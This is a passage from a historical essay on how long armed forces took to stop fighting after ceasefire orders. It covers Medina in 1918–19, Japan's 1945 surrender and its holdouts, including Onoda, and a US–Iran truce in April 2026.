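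When the same message arrived in cipher on 30 November, Fakhri asked for signed instructions. He then sent a British messenger away for four days because he was busy with the Prophet's birthday. The Allies threatened to destroy the Ottoman forts at the Dardanelles if he didn't give up the city.

On 18 December Fakhri's former adjutant, Captain Ziya, arrived from Istanbul with an order signed by the minister. Ziya also brought a warning that the government would treat Fakhri as a mutineer if he kept disobeying (Strohmeier 2013, *Fakhri (Fahrettin) Paşa and the end of Ottoman rule in Medina (1916-1919)*). Fakhri answered that the armistice covered the province of Hijaz and that Medina was a separate district. He now demanded a decree from the sultan. He also told his officers that Medina could serve as security in the peace negotiations, and that as guardian of the Prophet's tomb he could not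 hand the city to an unbeliever or to rebels.

Fakhri later told the British that he would have complied at once if he had received the sultan's decree at the start. This is hard to believe. The Arab Bulletin points out that he didn't mention a decree until he had run out of other pretexts. His chief of staff, Emin, expected him to hold out even if one came.

Many of his soldiers, however, really did not know about the armistice, because Fakhri kept the news from them. He censored the mail and had newspapers burned unread in front of him, according to the Arab Bulletin. Emin learned more from Ziya, circulated the armistice terms among the officers, and then deserted. Whole units followed. By Strohmeier's account, more than a tenth of the garrison died between the start of November and mid-January, many of them weakened by hunger or ill with influenza, and the deputy chief physician reported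 30 to 50 deaths a day.

Fakhri's officers signed a surrender agreement on 7 January 1919. He still would not leave, and on 9 January his own men arrested him at the Prophet's tomb. The British general Reginald Wingate described this as Fakhri's surrender on the 10th (Wingate, 1919). The sultan's decree arrived three days later.

Medina's lag was 72 days. The surrender order took 11 days to arrive. For the next 38 days Fakhri could claim to doubt it, though he was probably stalling for much of that time. For the last 23 days he openly refused to surrender, and better communications with Istanbul would not have shortened this period. His refusal ended because the people under him became better informed.

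### Weapons that take no orders

Naval mines stayed dangerous after every commander had complied with the armistice. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 of them across the North Sea between Orkney and Norway to trap German submarines. The mines could not be switched off by signal, and they could sink a friendly merchant ship as easily as an enemy submarine.

The armistice required Germany to reveal where it had laid minefields outside its own waters, but crews still had to clear them. In the North Sea belt, American minesweepers dragged cables through the water to cut the mines loose or set them off. Many mines had already sunk or exploded, but the sweepers had to search the whole area anyway. They finished at the end of September 1919, more than ten months after the fighting ended on the Western Front.

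## Japan's surrender, 1945: orders that had to be believed

In August 1945 Japan had about 3.5 million soldiers and sailors outside its main islands, according to *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter of General Douglas MacArthur's official report on his campaigns. They were as far apart as Manchuria, Burma and the Solomon Islands, and some had no working link to Tokyo. Here, acceptance was the hardest of the three parts of an actor's lag (receiving the order, accepting it and stopping). The Japanese army had taught its men that surrender was a disgrace, so an officer who got an order to surrender could easily take it for an enemy trick.

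### A forged order on the last night

The Naval History and Heritage Command explains that any major decision about the war needed the unanimous consent of Japan's Supreme Council. The council was divided until the Emperor intervened. The army still would not admit defeat and, according to *Japan's Longest Day* (Hando, 1968), insisted that it alone knew what was best for the country.

On the night of 14 August the Emperor recorded a speech accepting the Allied terms, and a group of officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to stop the broadcast. They killed General Takeshi Mori, the commander of the Imperial Guards Division, and put his seal on a false order for his regiments to occupy the palace. The guards obeyed and cut the palace off for several hours while the plotters searched for the recording, which a court official had hidden.

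The coup collapsed around dawn, after General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo region, went to the guards in person and told them the order was false. Hatanaka shot himself shortly before the broadcast. The war minister, Korechika Anami, had opposed the terms but refused to join the coup, and killed himself the same morning.

### From the broadcast to the signing

| Date | Event |
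|---|---|
| 15 August, noon | Japanese radio broadcasts the Emperor's speech |
| 16 August, 4 p.m. | The Emperor orders all his forces to cease hostilities immediately |
| 17 August | Three princes leave Tokyo to carry the order to the main armies overseas |
| 19–20 August | Japanese envoys meet MacArthur's staff in Manila |
| 28 August | The first American troops land in Japan |
| 2 September | Japan signs the surrender and issues General Order No. 1 |

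The Emperor had never spoken to his people by radio before the surrender broadcast, so hardly any of them could have recognized his voice. They had to trust the state broadcaster. His formal court language also made the speech hard to follow. He announced that Japan had accepted the Allied declaration but did not order the troops to stop fighting. A commander who heard every word could reasonably conclude that peace was coming and that his existing orders still stood.

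The actual stop order followed 28 hours later. Around noon on 16 August, four hours before the order went out, Japanese planes attacked about 12 Allied transports off the island of Shikoku. Tokyo itself reported the attack to MacArthur and asked him to keep his ships away from Japan until the order had taken full effect. Time's *The Surrender Job for an Emperor* noted that shooting continued even around Tokyo, where the order should have arrived fastest.

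American forces could stop much more quickly. Some carrier planes were already flying to Tokyo when their orders changed on the morning of the 15th. One wave attacked, but the second turned back before reaching its targets.

Contacting the enemy took longer. MacArthur's headquarters in Manila began calling Tokyo by radio at about 11 a.m. on the 15th and got an answer ten hours and forty minutes later, according to Military Review's *Surrender on the Air*, an official history of the messages. The two countries had not been in radio contact since 1942 and had not agreed on a frequency for arranging the end of the war. American operators tried English and two forms of Japanese Morse, broke into Tokyo's conversations with Geneva and Stockholm, and had a battleship call on the international distress frequency. Tokyo's operators kept sending commercial telegrams. When one of them replied to Manila,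 he apparently thought he had reached a Japanese station and began sending coded traffic.

The two headquarters then exchanged messages in uncoded English, so anyone could listen in or, with a strong enough transmitter, try to impersonate either side. MacArthur asked the Japanese to monitor their own frequency and report any unauthorized transmission.

At Manila the Japanese envoys asked for more time before the occupation began, because they could not predict how their soldiers and civilians would react. The Americans gave them three more days, and a typhoon delayed the occupation by another two. The envoys took home a draft of General Order No. 1, but Tokyo did not issue it until after the surrender was signed, 13 days after the envoys had received it.

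General Order No. 1 told Japanese forces to cease hostilities at once, lay down their arms, stay where they were, and surrender only to the Allied commanders it named. The text appears in Truman's *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers*. The list of commanders mattered most in China. A telegram from J.S.M. Washington (1945), the British military mission there, relayed a Japanese complaint that Chinese government and Communist troops were rushing in and separately demanding that the Japanese disarm. The order assigned those surrenders to Chiang Kai-shek, head of the Chinese government. Until 2 September, Japanese officers willing to disarm had no official instruction about who should receive their weapons.

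### Tokyo's forecast

The Japanese message of 16 August included an estimate of how long the order would take to reach the front lines and have its full effect. This is the whole forecast, set against what happened in each theater:

| Area | Forecast | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan itself | 48 hours | 18 August | Americans land unopposed on 28 August |
| China | 6 days | 22 August | Formal surrender on 9 September |
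| Manchuria | 6 days | 22 August | Organized fighting mostly over by 21 August |
| Korea | 6 days | 22 August | Formal surrender in the south on 9 September |
| Burma and most of the south | 6 days | 22 August | Fighting in Burma on 21 August; formal surrender of the region on 12 September |
| Bougainville, in the Solomons | 8 days | 24 August | Combat ends on 21 August; formal surrender on 8 September |
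| New Guinea | 12 days | 28 August | Formal surrender on 13 September |
| The Philippines | 12 days | 28 August | The commander has the order by 26 August and surrenders on 3 September |

For New Guinea and the Philippines, the 12 days covered only delivery of the order to local headquarters. Tokyo added that it was "difficult to foresee" whether and when the order would reach the front line.

The end of the fighting is a fairer test of Tokyo's forecast than the formal surrenders overseas, which came 6 to 21 days later than predicted. Most commanders stopped fighting well before they signed anything, and nearly all the local ceremonies came after the one in Tokyo Bay. Judged by when the fighting ended, the forecast was quite accurate. Collections WA's *World War 2, South West Pacific, Bougainville, 1945* dates the end of combat on Bougainville to 21 August, three days earlier than Tokyo had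 predicted. The formal surrender there came 18 days after combat ended, according to the PNG Remembrance Trail.

Compliance looks worse in Burma. The Shelby Daily Star's *Occupation to Begin Sunday* (1945) carried reports that Japanese troops were still fighting along a 300-mile front on the fifth day, despite millions of leaflets. On 20 August Allied fighters fired on Japanese troops who had surrounded a group of guerrillas, the first such air attack since the Allied commander there ordered a ceasefire on the 16th. Correspondents in Rangoon claimed, with no way of knowing, that the soldiers' ignorance of the surrender was a pretext. Tokyo had not expected its order to take full effect in Burma before the 22nd.

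In New Guinea the Allies themselves had trouble spreading the news. Betteridge's *World War II in the Pacific* describes the cease-fire order going out across the Sepik District by radio and by garamut, a drum made from a hollowed log. The Allies did not know where the Japanese commander, General Hatazō Adachi, had his headquarters, so they had to wait for him to come forward. According to Hook's *Final Japanese surrender in PNG*, Adachi had vowed to fight to the end, and isolated groups of his men were still fighting after 15 August. Only about 13,000 of his original 100,000 men were left when he surrendered. Hook dates the surrender to 13 September, and *Japan's Surrender* dates it to 11 September.

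### Princes, leaflets and newspapers

The three princes were the most convincing messengers Japan had. Prince Takeda flew to the Kwantung Army in Manchuria, Prince Asaka to the army in China, and Prince Kan'in to the southern armies by way of Shanghai and Saigon. A senior general might doubt a telegram, or tell himself that bad advisers had misled the Emperor, but he would have found it hard to do either when a member of the Emperor's family delivered the order in person.

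The army in China alone had more than a million men and had not lost its war, so a refusal there would have been a disaster. None of the three commands refused. It is unclear how much the princes contributed to this, because the same generals had also heard the broadcast and received the written order. By 17 August they also had a second imperial statement, calling directly on the army and navy to lay down their arms, as N.Z. Press Assn.'s *Hirohito Issues Second "Cease Fire"* reported. Some of what they heard from Tokyo worked against surrender. The Hindusthan Standard quoted a broadcast to the fighting fronts: "We have lost, but this is temporary."

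A prince carrying the surrender order by air needed somewhere to land and a promise from the Allies not to shoot him down. The flight routes that Tokyo sent to MacArthur went to the large headquarters on the mainland. None went to Luzon, New Guinea or Bougainville, where Tokyo expected the longest delays, so the troops there had to rely on the kinds of messages that were easiest to fake.

Leaflets were quick and cheap, but they fell from enemy planes. *Information War in Pacific*, published by the CIA, describes how the Americans dropped leaflets near caves and tunnels during the war to persuade individual soldiers to give up. A later leaflet announcing peace looked like another attempt to get them to surrender. Postwar surveys found that people in Japan's cities, however, had trusted American leaflets. Some of those leaflets had named cities that bombers would attack, and residents could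 find out within days whether the warning was true. A soldier in the jungle had no comparable way to check that the war was over.

The Americans also used loudspeakers, signboards and prisoners who volunteered to talk to their former comrades. Messages not meant for the holdouts sometimes worked better. Twenty Japanese soldiers hiding on the island of Corregidor, in Manila Bay, surrendered on 1 January 1946 after one of them found a newspaper while fetching water. An enemy was less likely to forge and plant a whole newspaper than a leaflet.

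### Yamashita in Luzon

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded about 40,000 people in the mountains of northern Luzon, many of them sick or wounded. Scattered fighting continued there after the Americans dropped leaflets reporting the Emperor's appeal. American commanders saw Luzon as an important test of whether Japanese troops would obey. On 21 August, nobody outside his command knew whether Yamashita was still in contact with Tokyo.

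The Americans found Yamashita's headquarters with the help of an American pilot whom the Japanese had captured and then released. They dropped letters on 24 and 25 August asking Yamashita to discuss surrender. His reply arrived on the 26th. He had received the order to cease hostilities and passed it on, but he had no authority to surrender until he received formal notice of the signing in Tokyo. He offered to send representatives in about five days, which the Americans rejected as too slow.

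Unlike Fakhri Pasha at Medina, Yamashita named one condition and kept to it. He came out of the mountains on 2 September, the day Japan signed its surrender, and signed his own the next day.

Yamashita's caution also delayed other commanders. General Shintaro Yuguchi, in the Cagayan Valley, had told the Americans that he would surrender as soon as he heard from Yamashita. After 3 September subordinate commanders quickly followed, and 2,900 men surrendered on Cebu and 1,400 on Negros. Waiting for word from one's own superior is a good defense against forged orders, but it lets a single isolated headquarters delay every unit below it.

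### Fighting the Soviet forces

The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria, and it continued its offensive after the Emperor's broadcast. Moscow held that he had made only a general statement and that Soviet troops would keep attacking until the Japanese laid down their arms.

*Claim That Not Enough Time Given* (Waikato Times, 1945) reported that the Kwantung Army had radioed the Soviet command to say its front-line forces had ceased all movements and to offer hourly notice of its intentions. It asked the Soviets to stop attacking, especially near the city of Mutankiang, and to agree on a radio wavelength. The Soviets reported that the Japanese had just launched a counteroffensive. Both sides may have been reporting honestly, because the order to stop fighting might not yet have reached every Japanese regiment.

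On 17 August Tokyo complained to MacArthur that Soviet troops were approaching Mukden and the Japanese were having great difficulty obeying the cease-fire while under attack. MacArthur could do little, because Soviet forces took their orders from Moscow. Organized fighting in Manchuria seemed to be over by the 21st, but the garrison of the Hutou fortress, on the Soviet border, held out until the 26th. Only 53 of its roughly 1,400 men survived.

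Some of the fighting began after the stop order. On 18 August Soviet troops landed on Shumshu, in the northern Kuril Islands, and fought the Japanese garrison for several days. They kept taking islands in the chain until early September, after Japan had signed the surrender. The Allies had promised the Kurils to the Soviet Union at Yalta in February, so the Soviets had a reason to take them while they could, much as Italy had used the last hours of its war in 1918. Better communications between Tokyo and Shumshu would not have prevented the battle, because the Japanese did not start it.

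### Hiroo Onoda

Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer trained in guerrilla warfare, arrived on the small Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. His orders forbade him to surrender or to kill himself. His superiors told him they would come back for him, though it might take three years, or five (History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*). After the Americans captured the island, he led three other soldiers into the mountains.

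| Date | Message | How Onoda's group took it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | A leaflet announcing that the war had ended on 15 August | Propaganda, since people were still shooting at them |
| Late 1945 | An air-dropped surrender order from Yamashita | A forgery, full of errors |
| February 1952 | Letters and photographs from their families | A trap |
| Later years | Search parties, leaflets and broadcasts | Enemy propaganda |
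| February 1974 | A visit from a Japanese traveler, Norio Suzuki | Friendly, but he could not give orders |
| March 1974 | A spoken order from Onoda's former commander | Genuine, and Onoda obeyed |

Their reasoning was defensible in 1945. The Yamashita order was genuine, but Yamashita was an American prisoner by then, and an American leaflet was a suspicious way for a Japanese general to reach his troops. Later, much of their evidence that the war was continuing came from their own behavior. They stole food, burned rice and attacked villagers, so the local police and the Philippine army hunted them, and they took each gunfight as proof that they still had an enemy.

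One of the four men, Yuichi Akatsu, slipped away in 1949 and surrendered the next year. The others saw this as a betrayal and became more suspicious. Philippine soldiers killed Shoichi Shimada in 1954, and police killed Kinshichi Kozuka in 1972, which left Onoda alone. Islanders accuse the group of killing as many as 30 civilians.

Suzuki, a 24-year-old college dropout, met Onoda on 20 February 1974. *Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) recounts that Onoda first watched him from the edge of the forest, wondering whether he was a trap. They became friends, but Onoda would not leave without orders from Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given him his last instructions. Suzuki took photographs back to Japan, and the government found Taniguchi working as a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi read Onoda an order relieving his unit of all duties. Onoda surrendered the next day.

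Taniguchi no longer had legal power to command anyone, since the Allies had dissolved the imperial army in 1945. Onoda accepted the order because he recognized Taniguchi and because his superiors had promised to come back for him in person. If Taniguchi had died first, it is unclear who else could have given an order that Onoda would accept.

This account assumes that Onoda didn't know the war was over. He had newspapers and a transistor radio, and the historian Beatrice Trefalt doubts his claim of ignorance. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote Onoda's memoir, later wrote a second book to correct the heroic story. Part of that book appears in Searching For Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*. Tsuda maintained that Onoda did know and chose to keep fighting. Ignorance is plausible for the first few years and much less so by the 1960s. If Tsuda was right, Onoda already knew the war was over when Taniguchi's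 order gave him an honorable way to stop fighting.

### Fast orders and convincing ones

An enemy who wants a soldier to give up will send him news of peace whether or not there is peace. Suppose a holdout thinks there is a 10% chance that the war has ended. He would expect to find a leaflet 90% of the time if it had ended, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, finding one should raise his estimate only to

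$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 14\%.$$

More leaflets would barely help convince a holdout that the war is over, because an enemy who can forge one can forge many. A visit from his old commander would be stronger evidence. If the holdout thinks such a visit has a 50% chance of happening in peacetime and a 1% chance during the war, it would raise his estimate that the war is over from 10% to about 85%.

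The numbers are invented, but they show why the two kinds of message had such different effects. The more convincing kind took longer to deliver. A plane could cover Lubang with leaflets in an afternoon, but before a commander could visit, someone had to find both him and the soldier, and one major could not visit every island. Sending the princes was a compromise. Three of them could reach the headquarters of most of the overseas army within days, and the generals there could pass the order down through channels their men already trusted.

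Preparation can ease this tradeoff. Onoda's superiors could have given him a secret phrase meaning the war was over, and Tokyo could have broadcast it on the first day. The enemy might have learned the phrase from a captured officer, so each unit would have needed its own. A larger obstacle was that the army would have had to plan for its own surrender while telling its men that this could never happen.

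### How many held out

No one has a complete count of the men who fought on or stayed hidden. A year after the surrender, American and Philippine patrols were still bringing in stragglers, many of whom had not heard of it. The best-documented cases from 1947 onward total a little over 80 men. They include 34 on Peleliu, who surrendered in 1947 after a Japanese admiral came to persuade them, and 19 on Anatahan, who gave up in 1951. One of the 19 warned the US Navy that some of the others had threatened to kill anyone who surrendered.

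Eighty-odd men out of 3.5 million is about one in 40,000. The true share was higher, because many others must have died in hiding without leaving a record, and the count omits soldiers who joined local insurgencies. Two of those soldiers laid down their arms in 1989 with the Malayan Communist Party.

The last confirmed holdout was Private Teruo Nakamura, an indigenous Taiwanese soldier in the Japanese army. He gave himself up on the Indonesian island of Morotai in December 1974, more than 29 years after his general surrendered the island on 27 August 1945. The general's surrender was the first large Japanese surrender in the Pacific after the broadcast.

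## The US–Iran ceasefire of April 2026: commanders with authority to fire on their own

On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized for Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbors. He announced that the council then governing the country had asked the armed forces not to attack the Gulf states, as long as the United States did not use their airspace or bases to strike Iran. Iranian forces launched new strikes almost immediately, and a backlash at home forced him to backtrack on the apology, according to The National's *It's not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026).

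The National, an Emirati newspaper, attributed the strikes to Iran's "mosaic defense", which it said left no official in Tehran able to reliably stop attacks. The episode is weak evidence for that explanation, though it may be right. Pezeshkian does not command the military, and his offer was conditional. Israel also bombed refineries in Tehran on the same day. The *Middle East Overview* (2026) from ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflict, found that Iranian strikes on Gulf energy sites peaked afterward. The commanders may have been retaliating, rather than missing or ignoring an order.

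### Built to fight without orders

Mosaic defense is meant to let a military keep fighting after its units lose contact with central command, much as Hiroo Onoda followed his last orders on Lubang for 29 years. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the more powerful of the country's two armed forces, reorganized around provincial commands in the late 2000s. Each was supposed to be able to fight on with its own men and weapons. Commanders in such a system need *pre-delegated authority*, permission given in advance to act without a fresh order. Iran's local commanders could make their own strike decisions, according to a New York Times live report of 8 April copied by the blog Librabunda (2026).

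The design was useful in this war because American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first week. If every launch had needed his approval, Iran's missile fire would have stopped, but it continued for more than five weeks. Iran has not disclosed how much authority commanders had to fire on their own. The long-range missiles belong to the Guards' Aerospace Force and the fast attack boats to the Guards' Navy, so a provincial commander did not necessarily control either.

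A unit that survives by hiding and keeping off the radio is also hard to reach with an order to stop, and by April Iran had an internet blackout and badly damaged command posts as well. An order is also harder to believe when nobody has seen the person who gave it. Japan's soldiers in 1945 could hear a recording of their Emperor, but Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had not appeared in public since taking over.

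A unit with standing permission to fire can keep firing until it receives an order to stop. Iran could have avoided this by making the permission expire unless Tehran renewed it, say every 72 hours, but then an enemy who destroyed Tehran's communications would have left the whole force without permission to fire within three days. A longer expiry period would let units fight on for longer after losing their leadership, but it would also let them keep firing for longer after a truce. Iran's leaders had chosen to make their units independent, unlike rebel leaders in South Sudan, who lacked control over their fighters.

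### The night of 7 April

President Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz by 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. About 90 minutes before the deadline, he accepted a Pakistani proposal and announced a two-week ceasefire, on condition that Iran open the strait at once. The times below are in GMT, which is four hours ahead of Washington, three behind Israel and Kuwait, and three and a half behind Tehran. They come mainly from the running logs in TWZ's *Trump Agrees To Ceasefire With Iran* (2026) and The Times of Israel (2026).

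| Time (GMT) | Event | Hours since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, about 22:30 | Trump announces the ceasefire; Iranian missiles set off sirens around Jerusalem soon after | 0 |
| By 23:26 | Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi says Iran will stop if attacks on it stop | 1 |
| By 23:43 | A US official says American strikes have stopped | 1¼ |
| 8 April, about 00:00 | Israel carries out its last acknowledged strikes on Iran | 1½ |
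| About 00:30 | Iranian state television reads out the supreme leader's order to cease fire; the last missiles are fired at Israel | 2 |
| 05:00 | A wave of drones begins to attack Kuwait | 6½ |
| 06:30 | An airstrike hits the oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island | 8 |
| About 10:00 | A drone hits a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main oil pipeline to the Red Sea | 11½ |

American forces stopped quickly, although they had little warning. A defense official told reporters that the Pentagon and the forces in the region "had no idea what was going to happen", according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026), and preparations for a massive bombing campaign had continued. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that at least one B-52 bomber flew back to England with its weapons still under its wings. Israel kept bombing a little longer, and its military said the final wave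 had hit dozens of launch sites and disrupted a larger barrage against Israel.

Iran's order to stop was unambiguous. The statement on state television said that this was not the end of the war but that all branches of the military should obey the supreme leader and cease fire, according to Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). The broadcast came about two hours after Trump's announcement, and until then Iranian batteries had no public order to stop. The missile fire at Israel ended at about the time of the broadcast. Both times are approximate, but they suggest that the units firing at Israel got the order promptly and obeyed it.

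### The attacks of 8 April

The firing then paused. An Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* describes warnings of incoming missiles in Israel and four Gulf states shortly after the announcement, then a lull, then new attacks. FDD's Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026) collected the daily counts that each Arab government published:

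| Country | 7 April | 8 April |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 missile and 11 drones in one barrage, plus others without a count | 17 missiles, 35 drones |
| Kuwait | 21 drones | 4 missiles, 42 drones |
| Bahrain | 9 drones | 6 missiles, 31 drones |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 missiles, 22 drones | 5 missiles, 9 drones |
| Qatar | Missiles, number not given | At least 7 missiles |
| Jordan | None | 2 missiles |

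Some of the fire on 8 April came before the truce, which was announced at about 1:30 a.m. Gulf time. Saudi Arabia had already reported its five missiles by then, but the UAE said it was counting only attacks since the ceasefire took effect. Bahrain's total was its highest of the week. If only a few units that had missed the order were still firing, the attacks should have been much lighter than on the day before.

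Kuwait said drones had severely damaged three power and desalination plants. Falling debris injured three people at a gas facility in the UAE and two people in Bahrain. In Iraq, Iran-backed militias attacked the American embassy and a US diplomatic center at Baghdad airport, although an alliance of such militias had announced a two-week halt.

The pipeline strike at about 10:00 GMT was the last attack that day with a reported time. On Thursday 9 April the UAE and Kuwait both said that they had not come under attack (Arab News, *UAE and Kuwait report no Iranian drone or missile attacks on Thursday*, 2026). That evening drones hit a Kuwaiti National Guard site. Kuwait blamed Iran and its proxies, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards denied having fired at anyone during the ceasefire and said that they would announce any strike publicly (Reuters, *Kuwait condemns drone attacks on vital facilities,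 Iran denies involvement*, 2026). Iran's own heavy fire therefore lasted roughly half a day after the announcement, with a pause in the middle.

### Who bombed Lavan?

Iranian state television said the attacks on Kuwait and the UAE followed the bombing of the Lavan refinery, which the national refining company called a "cowardly attack". Israel denied involvement. On 11 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had secretly bombed Lavan around the time of Trump's announcement (cited in Free Malaysia Today, *UAE attacked Iran last month, says WSJ*, 2026). The UAE did not deny it and pointed to its right to respond to hostile acts, according to Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran*.

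If the report is correct, one of the late attacks on 8 April came from the American side. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the ceasefire covered Israel and the Gulf Arab states. The Emirati pilots may have taken off before the announcement, or the UAE may not have considered itself bound by a deal others had made. Its foreign ministry was still asking for clarification of the terms that evening. Iran knew at once that someone had bombed Lavan, but the first public report of who did it came 33 days later.

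Retaliation for the bombing of Lavan can't explain the start of the drone attack on Kuwait unless one of the reported times is wrong. Kuwait said the attack began at 05:00, and the refining company said the bombing happened at 06:30. ACLED also records a strike on oil facilities on Siri, another Iranian island, after the truce began, but doesn't give a time for it.

### The prediction that orders would be late

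Barak Ravid of Axios, citing a White House official, posted on X that the United States expected it would "take some time for orders to get down to lower ranks" of the Guards. TWZ logged the post at 7:43 p.m. in Washington, a little over an hour after Trump's announcement.

The official spoke before the next morning's attacks, so the statement was a forecast and cannot count as a finding about why they happened. By Wednesday, though, other officials were using the same idea to explain the attacks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran would be wise to get a "carrier pigeon" to its troops in remote locations (Phillips, 2026, *Trump's Iran ceasefire rocked within hours amid reported missile, drone attacks*). Both governments had some reason to like this explanation. If the attacks reflected only a delay in carrying out the ceasefire, Washington did not have to respond by resuming the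 war, and Tehran did not have to admit that it had broken its word.

### Lag, defiance or a dispute over terms

Late orders, deliberate defiance and a disagreement over the terms should leave different traces.

| Evidence | Late orders | Defiance | Disputed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fades within hours or days as the news spreads | Continues or recurs after everyone has heard | Continues until the sides settle the dispute |
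| Who fires | Remote or cut-off units | Units under the same commanders each time | Any unit, including well-informed ones |
| Targets | Those in the old orders | Those that would wreck the deal | Those linked to the alleged breach |
| What leaders say | They disown the attack and repeat the order | They disown it, but it happens again | They claim it and cite a breach by the other side |
| What stops it | A message | Removing or winning over the commander | A new agreement on the terms |

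Late orders fit the rapid decline. They may also be the best explanation for the early drones over Kuwait, if those came from a unit still carrying out the previous day's plan. But they fit badly with the lull and the renewed barrages, because a unit that has not heard of a truce has no reason to pause for several hours and then resume, although a new batch of drones might not have been ready until morning.

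Some of Iran's top leaders resisted a deal. Its military leaders thought that control of the strait gave them the upper hand and wanted to double down, according to The New York Times' *Inside the White House scramble for a ceasefire deal with Iran* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Iran International, an outlet opposed to the regime, reported that Pezeshkian had accused senior Guards commanders of wrecking the chances of a ceasefire by acting on their own. New Kerala's *Hands on the trigger* (2026) describes a joint message of 8 April in which the commanders of the Guards' Aerospace Force and Navy stressed their readiness to fight. They did not say they would refuse to stop, and the heavy attacks ended within a day. A commander set on destroying the truce would probably have kept attacking, since Iran still had about half of its missile launchers and thousands of drones, according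 to CNN's account of American intelligence from the week before.

Iran's leaders contradicted each other about the attacks, so their statements are hard to use as evidence. State television linked the strikes on Kuwait and the UAE to Lavan. A day later, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026), the Guards insisted that the armed forces had "absolutely not launched any projectiles towards any country" during the ceasefire. Both statements can be true only if the Guards thought the ceasefire began later than everyone else did. Launch locations from radar tracks would be better evidence, because they could show whether the drones came from one isolated base or from several at once.

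Some of the later drones probably did not come from Iran. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Iraqi militias were likely behind at least some of the attacks on Gulf states in the following days, including seven drones that Bahrain intercepted on 13 April. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain both summoned Iraq's ambassador over such attacks. Iran supplies the militias with drones, so the wreckage alone would not show who had launched them.

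It seems most likely that orders to stop were slow to arrive overnight and that Iranian forces then retaliated for Lavan. Pre-delegated authority may have connected the two. Araghchi had promised that Iran would stop *if* attacks on it stopped. A commander who knew of the truce but saw Lavan burning could conclude that this condition had failed and that he still had permission to fire. When many commanders hold such authority, each can decide for himself whether the other side has broken the agreement.

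### A truce without an agreed text

There was no public text setting out when the ceasefire began, where it applied and what it prohibited, the three things drafters should settle first under UN guidance. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said it was effective immediately. One White House official told Axios it would begin when Iran reopened the strait, and about an hour later a US official said it was already in force. Two weeks later, Trump said it would end on Wednesday evening, 22 April, while Pakistan's information minister said 7:50 p.m. on Tuesday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump extends ceasefire and points to 'fractured' Iran leadership as negotiations falter*.

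The biggest disagreement was over Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an armed group allied with Iran. Sharif and Iran both said the truce applied there, while Israel and the United States said it did not. Vance called this a "legitimate misunderstanding" on Iran's part, but Sharif, the mediator, had understood the deal the same way.

Three Lebanese sources told Reuters that Hezbollah stopped firing early on 8 April. Later that day 50 Israeli jets dropped about 160 bombs on Lebanon in ten minutes, the largest wave of strikes there since the war began. Lebanon's health ministry counted 182 dead and 890 wounded from the day's strikes and expected the numbers to rise. Israel's military said it had planned the operation regardless of the ceasefire. Israeli commanders knew about the truce and were following their government's reading of it, so better communications could not have prevented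 the strikes.

Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues reported in *Ceasefire is threatened as Israel expands Lebanon strikes and Iran closes strait* (2026) that Iran responded by closing the strait again. The White House said that reports of a closure were false and that traffic had increased. On 10 April two ships crossed, compared with 130 to 160 a day before the war, according to TWZ's *Iran's Chokehold On Hormuz Remains On The Eve Of Peace Talks* (2026). The large Israeli strikes came after the morning's attacks on Kuwait and the UAE, so they can't have caused those attacks, but they would explain the renewed closure well.

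Trump asked Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to scale back the strikes, according to TWZ's *Iran ceasefire hangs in balance as Israel bombards Lebanon*. A separate ten-day ceasefire in Lebanon began on 16 April. The parties took eight days to resolve an ambiguity about Lebanon that one sentence could have settled, if they had been able to agree on it. They may have left the point vague because an explicit answer would have prevented a deal.

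The measured lag depends on how disputes over the agreement's terms are resolved. If the agreement only required Iran and the United States to stop shooting at each other, nearly everyone had complied within a day or so. If it also covered Lebanon, the lag was at least eight days. If it required the immediate and complete opening of the strait, as Trump's announcement did, Iran never complied.

### Open on Friday, closed on Saturday

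On 17 April Araghchi announced that the strait was "completely open" to commercial ships. The Guards' Navy criticized his statement and set conditions for passage. At least nine ships left through Omani waters over the next day or so. On 18 April the Guards warned by radio that the strait was closed, and fast boats probably attacked at least four ships, which turned back.

Late orders are a poor explanation here, because the truce was ten days old and the Guards' Navy had publicly answered the foreign minister. The joint military headquarters defended the closure as a response to the American naval blockade of Iranian ports, which had begun on 13 April (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth Urges Iran to 'Choose Wisely' During Epic Fury Ceasefire, Blockade*). The Supreme National Security Council, which had accepted the truce on Iran's behalf, also said that Iran would control traffic until the war ended.

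The Institute for the Study of War thinks the attacks were deliberate, and that the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, wanted to pressure Washington and show other Iranian officials that he controlled the negotiations. Its account of the power struggle relies partly on opposition media. The ships under fire seem to have been using the route that Iran itself had prescribed, and one of them was probably Iranian, which fits less well with a deliberate attack. Local forces could have fired on them by mistake while carrying out a deliberate closure.

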